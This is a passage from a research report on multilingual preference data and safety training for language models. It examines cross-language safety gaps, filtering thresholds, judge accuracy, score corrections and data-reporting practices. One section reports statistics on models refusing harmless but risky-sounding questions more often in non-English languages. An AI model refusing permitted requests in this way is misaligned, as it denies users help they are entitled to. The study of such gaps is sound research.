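| Trained on example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Training on example answers reduced the share of harmful responses by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. Since the training data was balanced across languages, a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the lack of pretraining text in the low-resource languages.

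That is plausible, but their direct test supports it only weakly. They repeated the training on example answers with a version of Llama 2 that had more multilingual pretraining. The share of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

The translated data may also have been worse in the low-resource languages. The reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Weak pretraining or garbled translations could have caused the low accuracy.

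The measurements are also uncertain because only about a quarter of the answers in low-resource languages were relevant to the request and counted toward the harmful share. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests like this can fail to distinguish unsafe behaviour from a basic inability to write the language.

If the same result held for preference pairs that a filter removed, losing them would have made Llama 2 only slightly worse in Hausa or Igbo, because it had learned little from data in those languages. Newer models may lose more. GPT-6.1 checks factual answers in Yoruba almost as well as in English, and a model that understands a language that well could plausibly learn much more from preference pairs in it.

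### Leaving out six European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They created preference pairs in 12 European languages. Each pair has a harmful request, a refusal labelled as better and a harmful answer labelled as worse. They then used DPO to train two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other developers had already altered to remove refusals. The lower-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

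The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers in that group.

| Languages in training | Pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

For the 70B model, English pairs alone achieved 88% of the reduction in the harmful share that pairs in all 12 languages did. But with only the high-resource pairs, the harmful share was more than six times as high as with all 12 languages. Without the lower-resource pairs, it rose from 1.5% to 11.1% in Slovenian and fell from 0.6% to 0.1% in Polish.

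The 8B model had a lower harmful rate without the lower-resource pairs, but that rate doesn't measure which language it answers in. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe but is less useful to someone who asked in Slovak.

The high-resource set was also half the size of the full one, so some of the 70B model's increase could be due to having less data. Further runs on the 8B model give a fairer comparison, since each used 2,889 pairs in a single language. For Czech and Slovenian, training on pairs in the language itself worked better than training on English pairs, but it worked worse for Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian. After training on Latvian pairs, 8.1% of Latvian answers were harmful, compared with 6.2% after training on English pairs.

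Some of these differences may be noise, since Krasnodębska and colleagues report one result per setting. When they removed only the English pairs, the 70B model's harmful rate in Polish rose from 0.6% to 8.3%, even though all the Polish pairs remained. The results are good evidence that English-only training can leave a safety gap between languages in a large model, but weaker evidence about how much a language's own pairs matter.

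These models had also refused harmful requests before other developers removed that behaviour, and restoring it may need less data than teaching something new. The lower-resource languages here have much more text online than Yoruba or Hausa.

### Gaps in more recent models

Recent models still behave differently across languages after safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions whose refusals had been removed. They tested English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and measured two things:

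- **Safety gained:** how much less often the normal model gave unsafe answers.
- **Helpfulness lost:** how often GPT-5-mini found the version without refusals more helpful on harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill weeds.

The models lost more helpfulness in most other languages than in English, and in many they also gained less safety. In Chinese, most of the models gained nearly as much safety as in English but lost more helpfulness. Qwen3-32B lost less helpfulness in some languages than in English, but it also gained less safety in them. A low rate of unnecessary refusals in a language can therefore mean that safety training had little effect in that language.

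These results don't show whether missing preference data caused the gaps, because the developers haven't published their safety data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* likewise couldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

To get around this, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model. They trained both on 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples in six languages. On harmless questions that sounded risky, the judge preferred the version without safety data 57.9% of the time in English, but only 39.5–43.8% of the time in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

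The English safety data therefore seems to have changed the model's answers less in other languages. The comparison probably understates this, because the version without safety data had extra training in those languages, which should have made its answers there more appealing. But the experiment didn't test a version with safety data in all the languages, so we can't tell how much of the difference such data would remove.

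*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one, which is closer to what DPO trains. On 100 translated pairs, three models favoured the safe answer by a smaller margin in lower-resource languages. The margin also gave some indication of how safely a model behaved in each language.

There is little other research to draw on. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even high-resource languages other than English received minimal attention. It also found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that papers on English often documented the language poorly.

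*When Data is the Algorithm*, which studies how to choose preference data, labelled the language of the pairs it examined. It didn't use language to select pairs because language wasn't significantly correlated with performance after training. But if the performance tests are mostly in English, they won't show whether dropping Swahili pairs makes a model worse in Swahili.

### Separating the causes

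A gap between languages can come from weak pretraining, too few preference pairs or wrong labels. Each would respond differently to a change in the data:

| Main cause | Add correctly labelled pairs | Correct the existing labels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pretraining | Little change | Little change | Balanced data helped low-resource languages less in Llama 2 |
| Too few pairs | Gap narrows | Little change | Pairs in all 12 languages helped Llama 70B most |
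| Wrong labels | Gap may narrow | Gap narrows | The Llama 2 reward model did no better than guessing in low-resource languages |

A consistency filter can't affect pretraining. Of the other two causes, it worsens the shortage of preference pairs but usually reduces the share of wrong labels.

Losing the pairs that a swap filter removes may matter less than it seems. Without the filter, a developer who showed the judge each pair once, in a random order, would label these pairs correctly half the time. In the worked example with 2,000 Swahili pairs, the two-verdict filter removes 420 correctly labelled pairs and 420 mislabelled ones. Training on them would push the model toward the worse answer about as often as toward the better one. They would be useful mainly if a person or a better judge relabelled them.

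Stricter filters discard more correct labels. In the same example, nearly two-thirds of the Swahili labels that the five-verdict filter removes are correct. Some of the removed pairs have verdicts split 4–1, and the majority verdict on those would be right 93% of the time. We should therefore expect a strict filter to do more harm than a simple swap filter, unless the judge repeats its errors so often that the extra verdicts add little information.

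### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would need to vary the filter and the balance between languages separately. Suppose they start with 5,000 English pairs and translations of the same pairs into Swahili. If the judge is as accurate as in the worked example and its errors are independent, the five-verdict filter keeps 2,952 English pairs and 852 Swahili ones. The researchers could then train four models on 1,704 pairs each:

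| | Equal shares | Shares left by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 852 English, 852 Swahili | 1,322 English, 382 Swahili |
| Unfiltered pairs | 852 English, 852 Swahili | 1,322 English, 382 Swahili |

If the filtered model with equal shares behaves better in Swahili than the filtered model with unequal shares, the loss of balance does harm. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models that both have equal shares shows how much the filter helps by removing wrong labels. The most practical comparison is between the filtered model with unequal shares and the unfiltered model with equal shares, because it shows whether the filter makes the model better or worse in Swahili overall when the total amount of data is fixed.

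Repeating the experiment with labels from Swahili speakers would show how much of any remaining gap comes from the judge's mistakes. Repeating it on a model with more Swahili pretraining would test the role of pretraining.

No published study appears to have done all this, though several have done parts of it. Devine compared a filtered half of Mitsu with a random half, but didn't balance the languages or test chat in any of the smallest ones. Dang and colleagues varied the number of languages while keeping the total amount of data fixed, but didn't test a consistency filter. Krasnodębska and colleagues used only pairs that had passed two safety classifiers, so they had no unfiltered pairs for comparison.

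The experiment wouldn't need much data. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) translated 3,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. But the two responses in a translated pair differ in quality by roughly the same amount in every language, so the experiment would also need pairs that models had written directly in each language.

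The tests would have to be fairly large. If two models are about equally good, a comparison on 200 Swahili prompts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which could hide a moderate loss. With 1,400 prompts, the margin falls to about 3 points. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times, because results can vary by chance even with the same data.

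## Do per-language thresholds and other remedies work?

Per-language thresholds can give every language a similar retention rate, but they can't make a judge's verdicts more accurate. They work fairly well when a reward model scores a whole language too high or too low. In a consistency filter, they help much more when developers collect several verdicts on each pair than when they collect only two. Switching to a better judge usually helps more than adjusting thresholds, and can cost less than $100 for 10,000 pairs.

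No published trial appears to have compared global and per-language thresholds in a consistency filter. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as filtering web pages. *CONGRAD* (2025), which proposes a filter for multilingual preference pairs, calls systematic filtering of preference data underexplored.

### How a per-language threshold works

To set per-language thresholds, a developer could take three steps:

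1. Measure agreement on each pair, such as how many of five verdicts match.
2. Choose a share of pairs to keep, such as 60%.
3. In each language separately, find the cut-off that keeps about that share.

In the worked example, the judge is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. Requiring all five verdicts to match keeps 59% of the English pairs and 17% of the Swahili pairs. Requiring only four of the five to match in Swahili keeps 56% of the Swahili pairs.

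Having only two verdicts per pair doesn't allow such a middle setting. The verdicts match on 58% of the Swahili pairs. To keep 82%, the English rate, the developer has to add pairs with contradictory verdicts, and any label on those is no better than chance. The table shows both options for the 2,000 Swahili pairs, assuming independent errors.

| Swahili rule | Pairs kept | Right labels | Wrong labels | Label accuracy |
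|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two verdicts match | 1,160 (58%) | 980 | 180 | 84% |
| The same, plus 480 contradictory pairs | 1,640 (82%) | 1,220 | 420 | 74% |
| All five verdicts match | 341 (17%) | 336 | 5 | 99% |
| At least four of five match | 1,118 (56%) | 1,056 | 62 | 94% |

With two verdicts, matching the English rate adds 240 right labels and 240 wrong ones, so the model learns almost nothing from the extra pairs. With five, the looser cut-off adds 720 right labels and only 57 wrong ones, so the extra pairs are much more useful. The gain would be smaller if the judge repeated its errors.

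The developer could also equalise the rates by cutting English's rate to 58%. This would restore Swahili's original 20% share of the dataset, but only by discarding 1,920 English pairs, nearly all of them correctly labelled.

### Equal rates can shrink a small language

Equalizing retention rates across languages makes sense only if the judge is to blame for low rates. In Mitsu, the global threshold kept a larger share of the Greek data than of the English, probably because the Greek answers differed more in quality. Devine's counts by language let us calculate what would have happened if he had kept the most consistent half of each language's data instead. The table rounds down when halving odd counts.

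| Language | All prompts | Kept by the global half cut | Kept by a half cut per language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 42 | 48 | +6 |
| Chinese | 95 | 41 | 47 | +6 |
| Spanish | 94 | 27 | 47 | +20 |
| Japanese | 90 | 51 | 45 | −6 |
| Vietnamese | 86 | 56 | 43 | −13 |
| Greek | 78 | 57 | 39 | −18 |
| 31 languages with 15 prompts or fewer | 161 | 99 | 71 | −28 |

Spanish gains the most in the table, though it hardly needs protection. The smallest languages lose more than a quarter of the prompts that the global cut had kept. Eleven of them have no prompts left, compared with eight under the global cut, because half of one prompt rounds down to zero. Rounding up would keep all 62 languages, but the smallest 31 would still have only 90 prompts, compared with 99 under the global cut.

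The Greek prompts that the new rule drops also have more consistent rankings than the Spanish ones it adds. Nobody has trained a model on this version of Mitsu, so its effect on chat quality is unknown, but there is no obvious reason to prefer it.

### Setting the cut-off on reference text

*FineWeb2* avoids this problem by setting many of its cut-offs for each language from a reference text in that language. For a rule that removes pages with too many short lines, for example, one method it tested finds the cut-off that would remove 10% of a language's Wikipedia and applies it to that language's web pages. If the web pages are much messier than Wikipedia, the rule removes far more than 10% of them. The standard is therefore similar across languages, but the share of pages kept can vary widely.

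The researchers compared five ways of setting cut-offs, including using the English values unchanged. They tried them on three groups of rules in nine languages, among them Swahili, Telugu, Hindi and Thai, and trained 207 small models on the results. Different methods won for different groups:

- **Rules about line and page quality, from the English FineWeb:** remove 10% of the reference text.
- **Gopher's quality rules:** remove the same share of the reference text as the English cut-off removes in English.
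- **Gopher's repetition rules:** set the cut-off as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English cut-off is from the English average. For this method, the researchers used web text as the reference.

*FineWeb2* also sets a separate cut-off for the language detector, which reports how confident it is that a page is in, say, Swahili:

cut-off = median confidence − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

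If a language's median is 0.95 and its standard deviation is 0.10, the cut-off is 0.85. For a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives 0.20, which is raised to the minimum of 0.3. To check the formula, the researchers trained models at a series of cut-offs, each removing another 5% of the data. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8, and Swahili did best with one of about 0.3. That cut-off still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, so the best setting for a language can discard most of its data.

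*FineWeb2* adds a stricter filter for small languages, based on word lists. A detector that rarely mistakes a large language for its small relative can still fill the small language's corpus with errors, because the large language has so many more pages. In some corpora, over 90% of the pages were in the wrong language. The researchers listed words that are common in each language and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the pages contained none of the listed words. For those languages, the researchers removed such pages unless the web address contained a clue such as the language's name. A manual check of three languages found that the share of pages in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases.

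Models trained on *FineWeb2* did better than those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though some datasets built by specialists for a single language did better still. The tests cover a tiny fraction of the corpus's more than one thousand languages. In 70% of its language and script combinations, more than half the pages come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and a good threshold can't add variety that the source lacks.

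A developer of preference data could borrow the approach by translating a few hundred pairs with known labels into every language and setting each language's cut-off to keep the same share of them. Swahili would then get a looser cut-off if the judge was noisier in that language, and more of the real Greek pairs would be kept if they were easier to judge. The main cost would be paying people to check the translations. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal.

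### Percentiles and agreement in 35 languages

*Judging Quality Across Languages* uses a method called JQL to select web pages by their educational value. Three people scored each of 511 English documents from 0 to 5, and the researchers machine-translated the documents into 35 European languages. They used the scores to choose three AI judges, then trained a small, fast scoring model to imitate each one.

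The three scoring models ranked pages similarly but used different scales, so a fixed cut-off such as 3 would have meant something different for each. The researchers used percentiles instead, keeping a page only if all three models scored it above their own 60th or 70th percentile. The table compares the results with those from *FineWeb2's* rules, averaged over 13 languages.

| Percentile | Text kept | Average benchmark score |
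|---|---|---|
| 60th | 4.8% more | 4.3% higher |
| 70th | 15.8% less | 6.7% higher |

At the 60th percentile, JQL increased both the amount and the quality of the data. But the scoring method changed along with the cut-off, so the comparison doesn't show how much the percentiles contributed.

The agreement rule also means that equal percentiles don't guarantee equal retention. At the 60th percentile, each model passes 40% of the pages. If all three pass the same pages, the filter keeps 40%, but if their choices are unrelated, it keeps 6.4%. The models' scores were highly correlated overall, so the real figure should be much closer to 40%. However, a language in which the models agreed less would lose more pages. The models' scores matched the human scores least well in Irish, Maltese and Basque. Since the human scores were for English originals, the test can't show whether the models recognise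 good writing by native speakers of those languages.

### Correcting scores that are too high

The clearest success for per-language thresholds is with reward models, whose scores for the same answer differ between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested a simple correction:

offset = average score in the language − average score in all languages

corrected score = original score − offset

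Subtracting a language's offset from its scores has the same effect as adding the offset to its threshold. In the earlier example, every Ukrainian answer scored 2 points more than its English original, and a threshold of 4.5 kept two of six English answers and four of six Ukrainian ones. The offsets are −1 for English and +1 for Ukrainian, so the thresholds become 3.5 and 5.5. Both languages then keep the same three answers.

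Real scores don't line up so neatly, but the correction still removed most of the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates:

| Type of question | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Hard chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Average | 33.4 points | 11.6 points |

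Averaged over the 16 combinations of reward model and question type, the gap shrank by 61%. The study also reports that the correction removed all variation in average scores between languages, but the arithmetic guarantees that result. The researchers seem to have used the same answers to calculate the offsets and to test them, so a developer applying offsets to new data should expect a somewhat smaller improvement.

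Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in how widely scores vary. The standard deviation of scores was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, and moving a threshold can't correct for that difference. 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores came from particular answers that scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Two languages could therefore have equal acceptance rates and still keep different answers.

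The correction also works only if answers are of comparable quality in every language. If a model writes worse answers in Swahili, subtracting the Swahili average hides the difference and lets more bad answers through. Language detectors also make mistakes on text that mixes languages, which can lead a filter to apply the wrong threshold.

An offset does nothing for a filter that compares two answers in the same language, since it changes both scores equally.

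### Minimum counts and repeated pairs

A minimum count per language stops a filter from removing any language completely. If Devine had kept at least four prompts per language in the half cut, or all of them where there were fewer than four, he would have kept all 62 languages by adding only 21 prompts to the 1,350. Languages with so few prompts would probably gain almost nothing from this, though. Devine's cap of 100 prompts per language stopped the largest languages from dominating but did not add prompts for the small ones.

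Upsampling (repeating a language's data) restores its share without adding doubtful labels. To bring Swahili back to 20% of the dataset, the developer would need to show the model each Swahili pair about 1.4 times after the two-verdict filter, or about 3.5 times after the five-verdict filter. This requires only extra training time, but it also repeats any wrong labels, and the model may memorise a small set of answers.

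*FineWeb2* provides some evidence for selective repetition. It removes duplicate pages but records how many copies each page had. It then repeats a page up to ten times if its filters removed few of the pages with the same number of copies. This generally improved the models. However, the method favours better pages within a language rather than smaller languages, and the results come from pretraining, so they are weak support for repeating a few hundred preference pairs.

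### Giving uncertain pairs less weight

Instead of deleting uncertain pairs, a developer can reduce their influence by multiplying each pair's training loss by a weight. If p is the chance that the label is right, a natural choice is:

weight = 2p − 1

A certain label gets a weight of 1 and a coin flip gets 0. With five independent verdicts from a judge that is right 70% of the time, the weights are:

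| Verdicts | Share of Swahili pairs | Chance the label is right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% | 0.85 |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% | 0.40 |

If the developer weights the English pairs in the same way, Swahili makes up about 15% of the total weight, compared with only 7% of the pairs under the strict five-verdict filter. Weighting requires no additional verdicts, but the developer has to know the judge's accuracy in Swahili. Using the English figure would give many doubtful labels almost full weight.

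Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, tested a related idea on multilingual preference data, changing DPO so that each pair's influence depends on the relative reward of its two answers. Their method beat existing ones by at least 16% on reward accuracy, which is how often a trained model favours the answer labelled as better. This is encouraging, but a model can also score well by learning wrong labels. The weights also don't come from repeated verdicts, so the result supports weighting by agreement only indirectly.

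### Using the judge's own confidence

Some judges output a probability with each verdict, so a developer can filter on confidence after a single call. Liu and colleagues tried this with Jev, using the probability it gave to its chosen verdict as its confidence. For comparisons, they first averaged the probabilities over both answer orders.

| Minimum confidence | Answer checking: accuracy | Answer checking: kept | Comparing answers: accuracy | Comparing answers: kept |
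|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 100% | 74.6% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 94.9% | 81.7% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| 0.90 | 98.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.95 | 99.2% | 28.0% | 86.7% | 38.2% |

Confidence is clearly informative, but the gains are expensive. When Jev compares answers, raising accuracy by 9 points means discarding nearly half the pairs.

These thresholds are global, and Liu and colleagues report only the share kept across all languages combined. The answer-checking test had equal numbers of items in 23 languages. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter kept 28.0% of items overall. It could have kept 28.0% in every language, or 29.3% in 22 of them and nothing in Yoruba. Jev was much less accurate in Yoruba than in English, so the shares kept probably differ. Counting the kept items by language would show whether they do, and would require no new judgments.

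### Averaging both orders

When judges give probabilities, averaging them over both orders can keep pairs that a swap filter would drop. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second. The average is 60%, so A becomes the preferred answer. A steady preference for the first position raises A's probability in one order and lowers it in the other, so averaging largely cancels it out.

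Averaging needs the same two calls as a swap filter and keeps almost every pair. Jev's average was exactly 50% on only 19 of the 5,166 MENLO pairs. Qwen3.8-27B's two verdicts conflicted on about 23% of the pairs, yet its average matched the human preference 74.7% of the time overall, slightly more often than GPT-6.1. Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the conflicting pairs alone, which a developer would need to know before keeping them. An average of 60% is also only weak evidence for preferring an answer, so averaging works best when pairs are weighted by confidence or must meet a minimum confidence.

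### Better judges

A more accurate judge is the only remedy so far that can raise both retention and label accuracy. It is also cheap for most preference datasets. At the prices Liu and colleagues report for MENLO, judging 10,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $59 with GPT-6.1, $12 with Qwen3.8-27B and $1.60 with Jev. Jev was far more consistent than Qwen, so a higher price doesn't guarantee a more consistent judge. But GPT-6.1 checked Yoruba answers far more accurately than either, and is probably worth the price for a developer with many Yoruba pairs.

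The worst judges are unusable in some languages at any threshold. Mikhailov and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini returned a valid verdict on only 1.9% of Yoruba items and LLaMA-3.1-8B on 12.9%. The choice between the top two judges matters little in most languages and somewhat more in Yoruba, the hardest one. Gemini-2.5-Pro came first in every language except Urdu, and the runner-up was within a point of the leader everywhere except Yoruba, where GPT-5 was 3.3 points behind.

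Adding judges is less reliable than replacing a weak one. A panel that must agree unanimously can make the loss worse, but a developer can also use several judges to correct one another's scores. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, found that GPT-4o scored the same software work 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11 points lower in Spanish. Their method estimates how unusual each judge is in each language, without any human labels:

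correction = judge's average in the language − judge's average in all languages − all judges' average in the language + overall average

They subtract this from the judge's scores in that language. Here is a hypothetical case with two judges:

| | English before | Swahili before | English after | Swahili after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Judge B | 70 | 40 | 65 | 45 |
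| Average | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

After the correction, judge A scores 10 points higher than judge B in both languages. In a test with five judges and 1,500 items in each of seven languages, the method raised the panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%.

The Swahili average is still 20 points below the English one. If both judges underrate Swahili, the method can't detect it, and Mahmood and colleagues say correcting such a shared error takes human labels or a trusted judge. The method can also erase a real strength, such as one judge's better knowledge of Swahili. Every judge has to score every item in every language, which multiplies the number of scores needed.

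Another option is to have a single judge reconsider items on which its verdicts differ between languages. In *When Languages Disagree*, this improved Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on all six tests, while a simple vote lowered it sharply on two and raised it slightly on the other four. The first round changed about 18% of verdicts on items with substantial disagreement, compared with 6% on items where the verdicts mostly agreed. With four languages and up to three rounds, one item can take 12 judgments as well as the translations, so a single call to a better judge would be simpler for many datasets.

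Developers can also avoid judging in the weaker language by comparing answers with an English reference, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their labels in other languages were more accurate when the English reference was more accurate, and choosing the reference at random made the trained models worse. The method therefore suits questions that have the same right answer everywhere, and is riskier for questions about local customs.

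### Sending unstable pairs to native speakers

Speakers of the language can label the pairs that the filter sets aside. In the worked example, the two-verdict filter sets aside 840 of the 2,000 Swahili pairs. If native speakers labeled 90% of these correctly, the developer could keep all 2,000 pairs, and 87% of the labels would be right, compared with 84% of the 1,160 that pass the filter. At three minutes a pair, the labeling would take 42 hours.

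The 90% figure may be too optimistic, because the judge's verdicts are often inconsistent when the answers are nearly equal, and people also find those pairs hard to compare. Speakers should be able to mark such pairs as ties, so that the developer can drop them without losing anything useful.

Tests with a second AI model suggest that sending uncertain items to another judge helps only if that judge is better at them. Liu and colleagues replaced Jev's verdicts with GPT-6.1's on the roughly 10% of items where Jev was least confident. On answer checking, this raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%, while replacing the same number of verdicts at random raised it only to 90.2%. On comparing answers, where GPT-6.1 was no better than Jev, accuracy didn't change. A native speaker is likely to be the better judge in a language the AI judge handles poorly.

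The speakers should also see a random sample of the stable pairs. In the example, 180 of the 1,160 pairs with matching verdicts have the wrong label, and a system that sends speakers only the unstable pairs would miss them.

### What a dataset maker could report

Outsiders could use four numbers per language to check whether a filter had dropped the language and whether the remaining labels were good. Dataset makers should take the pre-filtering count at the start of the pipeline, since Mitsu seems to have lost more languages before its consistency filter than the filter removed when it cut the data in half. They should calculate agreement over all the items that reached the filter, not just those that passed, and name the agreement measure they used.

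To estimate label accuracy, native speakers could check a random sample of the kept items without seeing the judge's verdict. If 84% of the labels are right, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 50 gives about 10. If a language has fewer kept items than the sample size, they could check them all. The first two rows below show the worked example with its two-verdict filter.

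| Language | Items before | Items after | Order agreement | Right labels in human-checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (example) | 8,000 | 6,560 | 82% | 198 of 200 |
| Swahili (example) | 2,000 | 1,160 | 58% | 169 of 200 |
| Language 1 | | | | |
| Language 2 | | | | |
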